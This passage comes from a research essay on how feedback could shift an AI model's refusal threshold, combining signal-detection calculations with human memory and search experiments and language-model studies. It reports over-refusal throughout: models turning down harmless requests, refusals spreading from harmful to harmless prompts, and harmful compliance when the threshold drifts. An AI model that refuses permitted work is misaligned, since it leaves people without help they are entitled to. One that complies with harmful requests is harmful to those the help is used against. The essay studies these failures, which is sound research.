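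Some refused users may leave without objecting, which slows the drift and also changes the base rate. At a threshold of 0, the assistant refuses 93% of harmful requests but only 7% of harmless ones. If half of all refused users left after one request each, the next round would contain about 107 harmful requests and 9,473 harmless ones, and the base rate would fall from 2% to 1.1%. The best threshold would rise to about 0.19, so part of any upward drift would be justified.

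But the people who leave may be mostly the honest ones. After two refusals, a nurse can look in a textbook, while someone set on misuse may keep rewording the request. In the topic with a 20% base rate, if half of the needlessly refused users left and everyone else stayed, the base rate would rise to about 22%. That would justify slightly more caution, which would drive away more honest users. One round would lower the best threshold only from −0.84 to −0.89, but the effect would repeat.

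The other possibility is that harmful requesters return once refusals fall. Suppose that by the time the threshold has drifted from 0 to 1, word has spread and the base rate has doubled to 4%. Of every 10,000 requests, the assistant then complies with 123 harmful ones instead of 62. The best threshold has also fallen to about −0.24, which leaves the assistant further from it than drift alone would have. The assistant still refuses most of the newcomers. If a fifth of refused users object, objections rise from 40 to 67, and 82% of them come from people it was right to refuse. To the developer, the increase would look like growing customer dissatisfaction.

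Some evidence suggests that people appreciate getting help with improper requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users in two collections of chatbot conversations tended to praise a model when it did not refuse their "inadequate requests". Satisfied users might well come back, but praise within a conversation doesn't show that they do. Helping could also reduce the number of improper requests, since someone who succeeds at the first attempt doesn't need to send more versions of the same request.

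### How common harmful requests are in real traffic

The base rate in the formula is the share of requests that an assistant should refuse. Published figures measure other things and range from less than one in a million to more than 40%.

The lowest base rate comes from a narrow topic, biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the human side of some 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and found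 no clearly concerning misuse. The 62 amount to about one flagged transcript for every two million exchanges, among paid contractors who had little reason to ask about weapons on the job.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of 45 people, is at the other end. An auditing model checked their chatbot conversations for risks and flagged 2,908 of 6,674 responses, or about 44%. A flag meant that a response might deserve a warning, which is a much lower bar than a refusal.

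Some figures count people rather than messages. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If every active user sent 25 messages a week and each of these users raised the subject in only one, those messages would make up 0.006% of the total. It is also unclear how many of them belong in p, since a person in that state needs a careful answer more often than a refusal.

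The base rate depends heavily on how requests with more than one plausible purpose are counted. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts users' intent into definitely benign, definitely malicious and unclear. The unclear category includes requests such as code for getting into one's own account that would also open someone else's. Suppose 2% of requests on sensitive subjects are malicious and another 10% are unclear. Counting the unclear ones as harmful raises the base rate from 2% to 12% and, if errors are weighted as before, lowers the best threshold from 0 to −0.64. Sexual content raises a similar difficulty because whether it counts as harmful depends on the developer's policy. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports on usage leave out erotic conversations, although other evidence shows that people have them.

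The measured rate of harmful requests also depends on where the conversations come from. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used set of a million conversations, comes from sites where people went to test and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that its sessions concentrate adversarial and explicit prompts near the start, so the dataset probably overstates the everyday rate. WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts, is closer to ordinary use. But the non-toxic release of its latest version, described in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so it can't be used to estimate how often harmful requests occur.

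Publicly shared chats, by contrast, understate the base rate of harmful requests. The security company Knostic found sensitive material in only 0.94% of them, most of it mild or academic, and its lead researcher observed that people present themselves well when others might be watching. *sharetrawl*, a much larger collection of 244,484 shared chats with harm labels for nearly all of them, has the same weakness. Companies hold the private conversations that would settle the question, but the researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that there is "no independent source to corroborate" what they publish.

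Rare harm is hard to count, even with access to everything. Suppose 0.2% of requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1.2% of all requests, six times the true rate. Most of those flags will be mistakes, for the same reason that most refusals are needless when the base rate is low. In Anthropic's review, the model's first count was 19 times the number of transcripts left for staff to examine.

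The formula takes a logarithm, which limits the effect of an error in the base rate. Even so, when d' is 3, a tenfold error moves the best threshold by about 0.77, which is a large shift. A developer who believed the base rate was 0.2% when it was really 2% would set the threshold at 0.77, and the assistant would answer 46 of every 200 harmful requests instead of the 13 it would answer at the best threshold. The base rate matters more when an assistant's sensitivity is weaker. At a d' of 1, the same mistake would move the threshold by 2.3.

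## Experiments with people: feedback on only some decisions

The drift equation assumes that a learner's threshold follows the feedback it gets. Psychologists have tested this on people by giving them feedback after only some decisions, or false feedback, and then measuring how readily they say "yes". In these experiments, a "yes" (select this company, search this passenger, I have seen this picture) corresponds to refusing a request, and a "no" corresponds to answering it. A person who grows reluctant to say "yes" is like an assistant whose refusal threshold c has risen. The experiments test whether lopsided feedback shifts a threshold, but not how often real users object or whether language models learn as people do.

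### Feedback only after a "yes"

An employer finds out how good an applicant is only by hiring them. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) studied this kind of selective feedback in *Constructivist Coding*. As Ghaffarzadegan describes the experiment, 64 people saw companies that differed on four numerical features, such as the number of staff, and selected the ones they expected to make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. Some features mattered up to four times as much as others, which people had to learn from experience.

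One group of 32 people trained on 120 companies and learned the outcome every time. The other 32 trained on 240 companies but learned the outcome only for the ones they selected, so anyone who selected half got as much feedback as someone in the first group. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

After full feedback, people selected 52% of the companies (95% confidence interval 44–60%), close to the true share of profitable ones. After selective feedback, they selected 33% (26–41%). Someone who selects a third of the companies when half are profitable misses at least a third of the profitable ones. Similarly, an assistant that refused a third of the requests in a test set where half were harmful would answer at least a third of the harmful ones.

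Elwin and colleagues nevertheless concluded that performance "was not impaired" by selective feedback. Both findings can be true, because moving the threshold slightly away from its best position barely changes accuracy. Suppose a person's sensitivity (d') is 1.5. If they select half of the companies, they are right 77% of the time. If they select a third, they are right 74% of the time. They pass over 43% of the profitable companies instead of 23%, but make up for most of this by selecting fewer unprofitable ones. This shift hardly matters if the two errors are equally bad, but it is serious if one is 50 times as bad as the other, and overall accuracy doesn't reflect that difference.

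The researchers attribute this to "constructivist coding", in which people fill in the outcomes they don't see with the outcomes they expect. Someone who passes over a company expects it to lose money, so they remember it as a loss. With a d' of 1.5, a person who selects 50 out of 100 companies will select about 39 profitable ones and pass over 11. If they remembered only the outcomes they saw, they would think more than three quarters of companies make a profit, and would probably select too many. If they counted every company they passed over as a loss, they would think only 39% make a profit, and would select too few.

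People selected too few cases. A model based on constructivist coding, the idea that people store an unseen outcome as whatever they think most likely, predicted selection rates of 34% after selective feedback and 48% after full feedback, close to the observed 33% and 52%. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three more experiments that support this idea, tested with a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember.

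The equivalent for an assistant would be a training set in which every answer without an objection counts as good. People fill in missing feedback this way without being asked, but for an assistant, the developer decides how to count answers that drew no objection.

### Selective feedback at low base rates

The effect seems to depend on the base rate, which was 50% in the company task. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, compared base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. At 50% and 80%, people who got feedback only after a "yes" (selective feedback) said "yes" less often than people who got full feedback. At 20%, both groups eventually said "yes" about equally often, but the selective-feedback group took longer to reach that rate. After 300 trials, people with selective feedback performed only slightly worse overall.

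Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower (2018), in *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, gave people a passenger-screening task much like the police officer's job in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. With selective feedback, people learned about a passenger only by searching them. This again led to fewer searches than full feedback at moderate and high base rates, but to more searches at a base rate of 10%. Making the task more uncertain worsened performance on every measure. The researchers doubt that a single explanation covers all their results.

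This is a problem for the drift argument, since an assistant's traffic probably looks more like the 10% condition than the others. Constructivist coding predicts a weak effect in that condition, because when few cases call for a "yes", the assumption that every "no" was right is nearly true. In the running example, with a threshold of 0, the assistant answers 9,158 requests, and only 13 of them are harmful. If it knew the truth about every refusal and assumed that all its answers were right, it would estimate the base rate at 1.87% instead of 2%, an error too small to explain much drift.

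The results are harder to explain with the simple error-correcting learner. If it treats every "no" as correct, its threshold should climb at any base rate. At a base rate of 20%, people's thresholds ended up no higher than with full feedback, and at 10% they ended up lower. Holzworth and colleagues describe the behaviour at 10% as "a more exploratory strategy". People may have searched more passengers because searching was the only way to learn anything.

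Searching a passenger reveals whether they are guilty, but an assistant trained on objections would not learn which requests were harmful by refusing more of them. It would just receive more objections. Ordinary training also doesn't make a model refuse requests in order to learn from the result. The case for upward drift at low base rates therefore depends on users objecting to refusals, including correct ones, while harmful compliances go unreported. The tendency that Elwin and colleagues found in people adds little support.

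### Feedback on one kind of error

Memory experiments are closer to the assistant's situation. In a recognition test, like the earlier one with faces, "old" is the "yes" response. A false alarm (calling a new item old) is therefore like a needless refusal, and a miss (calling an old item new) is like harmful compliance.

Psychologists have shifted people's recognition thresholds by changing the feedback on one kind of error and keeping the rest accurate. In one experiment, they sometimes told people that either misses or false alarms were correct. In another, they gave no feedback on either misses or false alarms. Both methods shifted thresholds markedly, and the shifts lasted for a considerable time after all feedback stopped. Giving people no feedback on misses closely corresponds to setting m, the reporting rate for harmful compliance, to zero in the drift equation. The lasting shifts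 suggest that ending one-sided feedback may not be enough to undo its effect.

*The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that matches the drift equation even better, although the researchers designed it to study how people come to distrust their memories. The 622 participants looked at 40 pictures of scenes and returned a day later for two recognition tests, each with 20 old pictures and 20 new ones. During the first test, the researchers told one group about every false alarm but no misses, and also told them, falsely, that about a fifth of their correct "old" answers were wrong. In the drift equation, a was 100%, b was about 20% and m was zero.

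Another group got the opposite feedback. The researchers told them about every miss but no false alarms, and also told them that about a fifth of their correct "new" answers were wrong. A control group got no feedback. No group got feedback during the second test, which produced the thresholds in the table. The last two columns show what the same thresholds would mean for the assistant in the running example.

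| Errors people heard about | Threshold c | Needless refusals | Harmful compliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, some of them invented | 0.40 | 281 | 27 |
| None | 0.16 | 475 | 18 |
| Misses, some of them invented | −0.15 | 867 | 10 |

Both shifts are in the direction the drift equation predicts, and they took very little feedback. The first test had only 20 old pictures, so people in the group that heard about false alarms were told of at most about four invented errors each, on average.

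Other information besides the individual messages influenced the second test. Between the two tests, the researchers falsely told each feedback group that they had made more of the relevant error than the average participant, and then reminded everyone of a bonus for the most accurate tenth. But the two groups' thresholds were already 0.40 apart during the first test, before anyone had heard this summary, and the gap grew to 0.55 in the second. The picture-by-picture messages therefore seem to have caused much of the gap.

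The researchers expected the feedback to work by making people distrust their memories, but distrust barely changed and did not predict people's thresholds. The researchers suggest that participants may instead have chosen a strategy, such as answering "new" whenever they were unsure. About 60% of participants said they had taken their supposed tendency to make errors into account. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 28 people who had questioned the feedback, so the results describe people who believed it, like the students who trusted the lamps in Friedman and colleagues' experiment. A developer who discounted doubtful objections might see a smaller shift.

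Praise for errors can also move a threshold. In *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions*, Scimeca, Katzman and Badre (2016) put 19 people in a brain scanner and showed them the word "Correct!" after about 70% of their false alarms, when they had called a new item "old". All the other feedback was accurate. Accurate feedback does not usually change recognition thresholds, but these people became more willing to say "old" as the test went on. The equivalent for an assistant would be users praising needless refusals, which seems unlikely to happen often.

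In the scans, activity in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps people learn from rewards, tracked how much better or worse the feedback was than expected. People whose striatum responded more strongly to this difference ended up with lower thresholds. The correlation was about −0.55, but with only 19 people this is a rough estimate.

A follow-up experiment without scans included false praise for misses, which is more relevant here because it resembles a user thanking an assistant for help it should not have given. Scimeca and colleagues predicted that this praise would make people more reluctant to say "old". Praise for a confident miss, where the old item had felt completely new, shifted thresholds more than praise for a hesitant one. If an assistant learned in the same way, thanks for help with a harmful request that looked innocent would raise its threshold more than thanks for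 help with a borderline one. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that chatbot users tend to praise compliance with improper requests, so the worry is not just hypothetical, although they did not show that such praise reaches training.

### Whether a shift spreads to other material

The calculations with three topics showed that drift is much more dangerous if objections about one topic also move the thresholds for others. In a master's thesis, *The Domain Specificity and Conscious Awareness of Learned Memory Biases*, Filiz (2024) tested for a similar effect in people. Participants took recognition tests that mixed words with pictures, and Filiz gave false praise for errors on only one of the two.

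In the first experiment, false praise for errors on pictures biased people's judgments of pictures but not of words. In the second, false praise for errors on words biased only their judgments of words. People did not notice what the feedback was for, or that it was misleading for only one kind of item. The bias can therefore be unintentional and limited to that kind of item.

The evidence is inconsistent, though, because each experiment produced a bias with only one kind of material. False praise had no effect for words in the first experiment or for pictures in the second. Words and pictures are also easy to tell apart, whereas questions about ordinary medicine and questions about pathogens share much of their vocabulary, so a bias could spread more easily between them.

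Scimeca and colleagues found some transfer of a different kind. The strictness or leniency that people learned in the recognition test carried over to free recall, in which they list whatever they remember instead of choosing "old" or "new". This suggests that people had changed how they judged their memories, and had not just become more used to giving one answer.

### Rare targets

Radiologists who read mammograms and security officers who screen baggage look for things that are almost never there. Answering "target present" is the "yes" in these tasks, so it corresponds to a refusal. When targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an early demonstration by Wolfe and colleagues, in which cutting the share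 of displays with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare, usually in 2–5% of displays, with their performance when about half of the displays had one. Thresholds were much higher when targets were rare, with an average effect (Hedges' g) of −1.80. The sign is negative because the researchers subtracted the threshold for rare targets from the threshold for common ones. The effect is in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary between people, so it does not mean that c itself moved by 1.8.

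Sensitivity did not change reliably, so people who miss more rare targets have mostly raised their thresholds rather than become worse at telling targets from everything else. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices in how far their thresholds shifted.

The true effect is probably closer to zero than −1.80. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which often happens when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the rest lacked enough data.

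Some of the shift is also sensible, because the best threshold rises as targets become rarer. The shift is a mistake only if missing a target is much worse than a false alarm, as with tumours.

The shift was about 0.97 larger on the same scale in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none, although the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication.

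Unlike refused users' objections, this feedback was complete, and people heard about their misses as well as their false alarms. It was still lopsided because targets were rare, so most messages confirmed that a "no" had been right. Caruso and colleagues think these confirmations strengthen people's expectation that targets are rare and make them more reluctant to say "yes".

A developer who counts silence as approval would give an assistant similar feedback, as in the earlier calculation with silent users. The human results make it more plausible that this steady approval would raise the refusal threshold. However, the assistant would get worse feedback than the searchers, who learned about the targets they missed.

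### Why the shift can reverse without feedback

When people get no feedback, making a category rarer can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues review work by Levari and colleagues, who asked people to sort items that varied continuously from one category to another. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, the threshold for the rare category falls.

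The proposed explanation is that people notice how often they say "no" and start to doubt their idea of what they are looking for. Accurate feedback removes the doubt by confirming that most of those decisions were right. Lyu and colleagues tested this directly and found that the threshold for the rare category fell without feedback and rose with it.

The reversal is less reliable when people search for targets. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, thresholds rose when targets were rare and people got feedback. Without feedback, thresholds did not rise, but they did not reliably fall below their earlier level either. Withholding feedback therefore keeps people from becoming too reluctant to say "yes", and sometimes makes them too willing.

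For AI developers, this is mainly a warning about the people who check an assistant's decisions. Suppose a company pays reviewers to judge whether requests deserved a refusal, and the share of harmful requests in their queue gradually falls. If nobody checks the reviewers' work, they may start to label milder requests as harmful, and training on those labels would lower the assistant's threshold for refusing. If the reviewers are constantly told that most requests are fine, they may miss more of the harmful ones. Although reviewers' thresholds can shift, their judgments are still better evidence than objections from users who wanted the answer.

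### Ways to move the threshold back

Wolfe and colleagues found a way to counter the low-prevalence effect without misleading anyone about individual decisions. They inserted short practice blocks with feedback and many targets into long stretches with no feedback and few targets. People became more willing to say that a target was present, and remained so when targets became rare again. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to people using the practice blocks, their only source of feedback, to estimate how common targets were.

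An assistant's developer could do something similar by training it on an extra batch of requests with known answers and a high share of harmful ones. The drift equation predicts the same effect, because when every error is corrected, the balance point is lower if harmful requests are more common. But the practice blocks worked partly because people got no other feedback in between. If an assistant kept learning from objections between batches, its threshold would start to drift upward again.

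False feedback can also shift people's thresholds. On 20% of the trials without a target, Schwark and colleagues told participants they had missed one. The participants then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also won and lost points for their decisions, so the feedback may not have been the only cause.

Kunar and colleagues removed the points and used mammograms, 4% of which had an added cancer. None of the 60 participants had medical training. After each block of trials, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real performance. They then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a control group, while their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without stayed about the same. Other participants read that they were missing about 16%, slightly fewer than most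 people, and their thresholds did not differ from the control group's.

In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues gave false feedback about both kinds of error. Misses did not fall, and false alarms rose. People criticised for both errors have no clear direction in which to move their threshold. A developer who responded to complaints by penalising both harmful answers and needless refusals more heavily would have the same problem, unless training also improved the assistant's sensitivity.

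A developer can get this effect without deceiving a model, by giving each reported harmful compliance more weight in training. But choosing that weight means choosing where the threshold should settle. The claim that participants were missing 40% of cancers made them more careful, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them careful to the right degree.

Giving people a reason to do well can also help, even without feedback. Participants who read about the medical importance of the mammogram task missed fewer cancers. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not people searching mammograms, perhaps because looking for cancer already seemed important.

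### How people differ from trained models

People may not store a threshold that feedback can move. Crossley and colleagues' first experiment suggested that late feedback slows the learning of a cutoff. Their second experiment used a task without a cutoff, in which people had to discover which of six features of a coloured shape determined its category. Each feature had only two possible values. Neither late feedback nor a longer wait between trials affected performance, so the problem with late feedback seems specific to learning a cutoff.

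The researchers then compared computer models of both kinds of learning. The results fitted models in which people learn which response goes with which stimulus, and ruled out every model with a stored cutoff except those in which late feedback disrupts the updating of the cutoff. Filiz's finding that biases stayed with either words or pictures also fits learned associations, but the transfer to free recall that Scimeca and colleagues found suggests something more general. It is therefore still unclear, even for people, which kind of learning is involved.

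Late feedback should matter less for a model than for a person. A person who hears about a mistake a few seconds late may struggle to connect it with the decision that caused it, but a developer can attach a complaint to a stored conversation months later and train on it as if it had arrived at once. Delay therefore hinders learning from harmful compliances less than the fact that most of them are never reported.

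Missing feedback also affects people and models differently. A person who passes over a company still forms a belief about it. A model learns by gradient descent, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce a measured error, and a reply with no score contributes nothing to that measurement. Training treats an unrated reply as right only if the developer, or a program that predicts users' ratings, gives it a good score. Constructivist coding is therefore a risk in the design of the training process, and developers can check for it by reading their code.

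The human experiments were also short. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback on 40 pictures, and Elwin and colleagues gave feedback on at most 240 companies. None of these experiments followed a rising threshold over tens of thousands of decisions, so they cannot show whether it would settle. People might well become suspicious long before then. A model in training has no equivalent of the 28 participants who questioned their feedback, unless the developer builds in a check.

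The most important difference between people and models may be in sensitivity. In the search experiments, people's ability to tell targets from harmless items changed little, so almost all of the effect of feedback was on their thresholds. Training a model changes the same weights it uses to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so objections to correct refusals could lower its sensitivity as well as raise its threshold. A practice block that lowered the threshold again would not restore the lost sensitivity.

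## Experiments with language models: separating the threshold from sensitivity

The drift equation assumes that feedback moves a model's refusal threshold (c) without changing its sensitivity (d'). Several experiments from 2026 measured the two quantities separately in language models. None of them trained a model on users' objections, so they are evidence about whether a threshold can move alone, but not whether objections would move it.

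### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority, such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly, or asking about unclear intent. Within each family, some prompts were vague ("Be safety-first when responding") and others gave explicit rules, including what to do when in doubt.

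The average c rose from 0.302 under "refuse" prompts to 0.553 under "answer" prompts, and it rose for all 13 models. In the running example, with d' held at 3, a shift of that size would cut needless refusals from 351 to 196 and raise harmful compliances from 23 to 34. Sensitivity changed less. The average d' was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told models to rely on evidence, and most other pairs of prompt families did not differ reliably in d'.

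The choice of prompt family had a larger effect on the threshold, c, than on sensitivity, d'. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d'. Making the prompts more explicit lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 and had no reliable effect on d'.

The evidence for the three frontier models is thin. They responded to only 28 to 30 requests, and the 28 that all 13 models responded to included just eight harmful ones. If each request were asked once, the standard error of c would be roughly 0.4 for a model with a d' of 3 and a c of 0, which is larger than the gap in c between "refuse" and "answer" prompts. Repeating the requests under many prompts averages out some of the noise, but eight harmful requests still can't represent harmful requests in general. The other ten models responded to 850 requests,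 and their effect sizes were 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d'.

The labels are another weakness. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. A human rater who checked 105 responses from the frontier models agreed with the final labels on 72 of them.

Even an irrelevant input can move refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

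### Training that moves the threshold alone

Drift would change the model itself, unlike a system prompt, which stops working when the developer deletes it. Dong and colleagues tested whether training can move a threshold without affecting sensitivity. They studied when models judge that an action is warranted, not when models refuse harmful requests, so their results apply to refusal only by analogy.

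Each of the researchers' questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and the model must say whether using the tool is wise. The humidifier would be a bad choice in a dangerously wet room. They used a rule to score how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, from −3 to +3, and "yes" is the correct answer when the score is above zero. They then plotted how often a model said "yes" at each score. The steepness of the curve measures the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's criterion. A high criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

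Most benchmarks only label each case right or wrong, so a criterion estimated from them depends on which cases the benchmark contains. The graded score gives every model the same zero point. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, despite having the same number of parameters.

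For the training experiment, the researchers copied each model and added a fixed direction to the copy's activations as it ran, which made the copy readier to act. They then trained the original model to reproduce the copy's answers without the added direction. In a separate run, they trained the original model on the correct answers. The table gives the results on questions the models had not seen in training.

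| Model | Sensitivity before | After copying | After correct answers | Criterion before | After copying | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

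Copying moved the criterion a long way in all four models. No model's sensitivity changed significantly, but this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. The researchers could rule out a change larger than 0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B but not in the other two models, and Mistral's drop from 0.59 to 0.42 may be real. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity in every model and brought the criterion close to zero.

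After copying, the models also became readier to act when tested on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. The gains in sensitivity from training on correct answers, however, did not carry over to other benchmarks.

The models partly learned to prefer the word "yes". When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift reversed too. But on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the models also became more ready to act, and in both models tested, copying moved the criterion further than training that only taught a preference for "yes".

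Objections resemble both kinds of training data, since some are correct labels and others only push the model towards answering. Training on objections could therefore slightly raise sensitivity on the kinds of request people complain about, and raise the threshold across a wider range of requests. A later section covers experiments with models trained on user feedback, which test this more directly.

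### How refusal training spreads

The earlier calculations with three topics showed that drift is more dangerous if lessons from one kind of request carry over to another. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this carry-over in models learning to refuse. They trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

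The probabilities of refusing both kinds of prompt rose together during training. For a while, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt asking what happens when a hurricane forms, although it rarely did so. Counting only actual refusals would miss this early change.

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with a result about how neural networks learn. If a model learns to refuse prompt x, the effect on a different prompt x′ is approximately:

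change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's outputs for prompts x and x′ respond to small changes in its parameters. If the adjustments that make the model refuse x also strongly affect its output for x′, K is high and the refusal spreads. K stayed high throughout training between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, so the refusals kept spreading.

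Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before refusal training. This stage separates the model's internal representations of 500 harmful prompts from those of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The model then goes through the same refusal training as before. With the added stage, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered on the OR-Bench benchmark rose from 34% to 71%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%.

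If every safe response counts as a refusal, those figures correspond to a rise in d' from about 1.2 to 2.1 and in c from −1.0 to −0.5. The conversion is rough, because a response can be safe without being a refusal, but it suggests that most of the gain came from better sensitivity. However, when another model compared the two versions' answers, it chose the refined model's only 45.8% of the time.

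The equation for K should also work in reverse, so that learning to answer a harmless request makes a model more likely to answer harmful ones that resemble it. In the same work, Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts that sound harmful, with helpful answers, to the refusal training data. Safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91% in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 95% in Qwen2.5-7B and rose in the smallest model. Learning to answer harmless requests therefore need not weaken refusals much. But the training data still contained 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts, and a developer who trains only on objections has no such examples to keep the threshold from drifting.

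The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how far they spread to harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compared training on stock refusal phrases with training on explanations of why a request is a problem. Models trained on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests. One possible reason is that a stock phrase fits any request, while an explanation ties the refusal to a particular harm.

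Training a model to refuse for one reason can even make it refuse for an unrelated one. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. When safety training came first, the models answered fewer factual questions correctly and lost general ability. Reversing the order avoided most of this damage, so how far refusals spread depends on the order of training as well as on the data.

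### Responses that are neither refusals nor full answers

The two-curve model has only two responses, but assistants also often ask questions, give partial help or suggest alternatives. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses, roughly twice the share of refusals. The researchers counted these questions as non-refusals, so a model that responded to a request for a weapon by asking about its purpose was scored as if it had helped.

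A rising c could therefore mean that an assistant has started to ask questions where it used to refuse. Needless refusals would fall, and harmful compliances would appear to rise, even though the assistant had given no harmful help. It might still give harmful help after the user replied, but a test with single messages can't measure that.

Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change which model looks better. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* measured how accurately models predicted their own refusals. When partial refusals counted, GPT-5.2 was right 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed because it seldom refuses in part. A developer who changed the definition between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in accuracy for drift.

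*A signal Improvement to signal detection* (Szalma and Hancock, 2013) uses a version of signal detection theory in which an event can belong partly to both categories. This version usually gives both the event and the response a value between 0 and 1. If a request is 0.3 harmful and the assistant withholds half of the answer, the result is 0.3 of a correct refusal, 0.2 of a needless one and 0.5 of a proper answer. This suits an assistant that explains how a poison works but leaves out the dose, though somebody must still decide that the request is 0.3 harmful. Safe-completion training, which rewards such partial help, comes up again with the designs for corrective feedback.

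*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals that the model writes from blocks by separate filters, which check requests before the model answers or check its output afterwards. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of harmless prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. If feedback drift halved the model's own refusals, the total would fall only from 23.6% to 20.5%, so a developer who tracked only the total could miss most of the change in the model.

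### One threshold or many

Some evidence suggests that refusal has a single control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, including harm, missing information and lack of ability. In three open models, each reason corresponded to a different direction in the activations, and many of these directions were only moderately similar. Yet adding any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly affected how the models refused, for example with a moral objection or a confused request for details.

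But this experiment can't show that sensitivity stays fixed. The researchers built the test so that each unaltered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, which means d' started at zero. They also pushed most of the refusal rates close to 100%, where further differences are hard to see.

Comparisons between models also point to a general tendency to refuse across types of request. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, along with control requests that models often refuse for unrelated reasons. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. Models that refused many requests of one type also tended to refuse many of the others, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings).

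The topic still made a large difference. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. They also refused more when a request concerned government, health or someone's legal standing. These differences don't necessarily mean that a model has several thresholds, because taking power from a society may score as more harmful against the same threshold. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need requests on each topic clearly labelled as harmful or harmless, but the power-shifting requests in PowerBench have no such labels.

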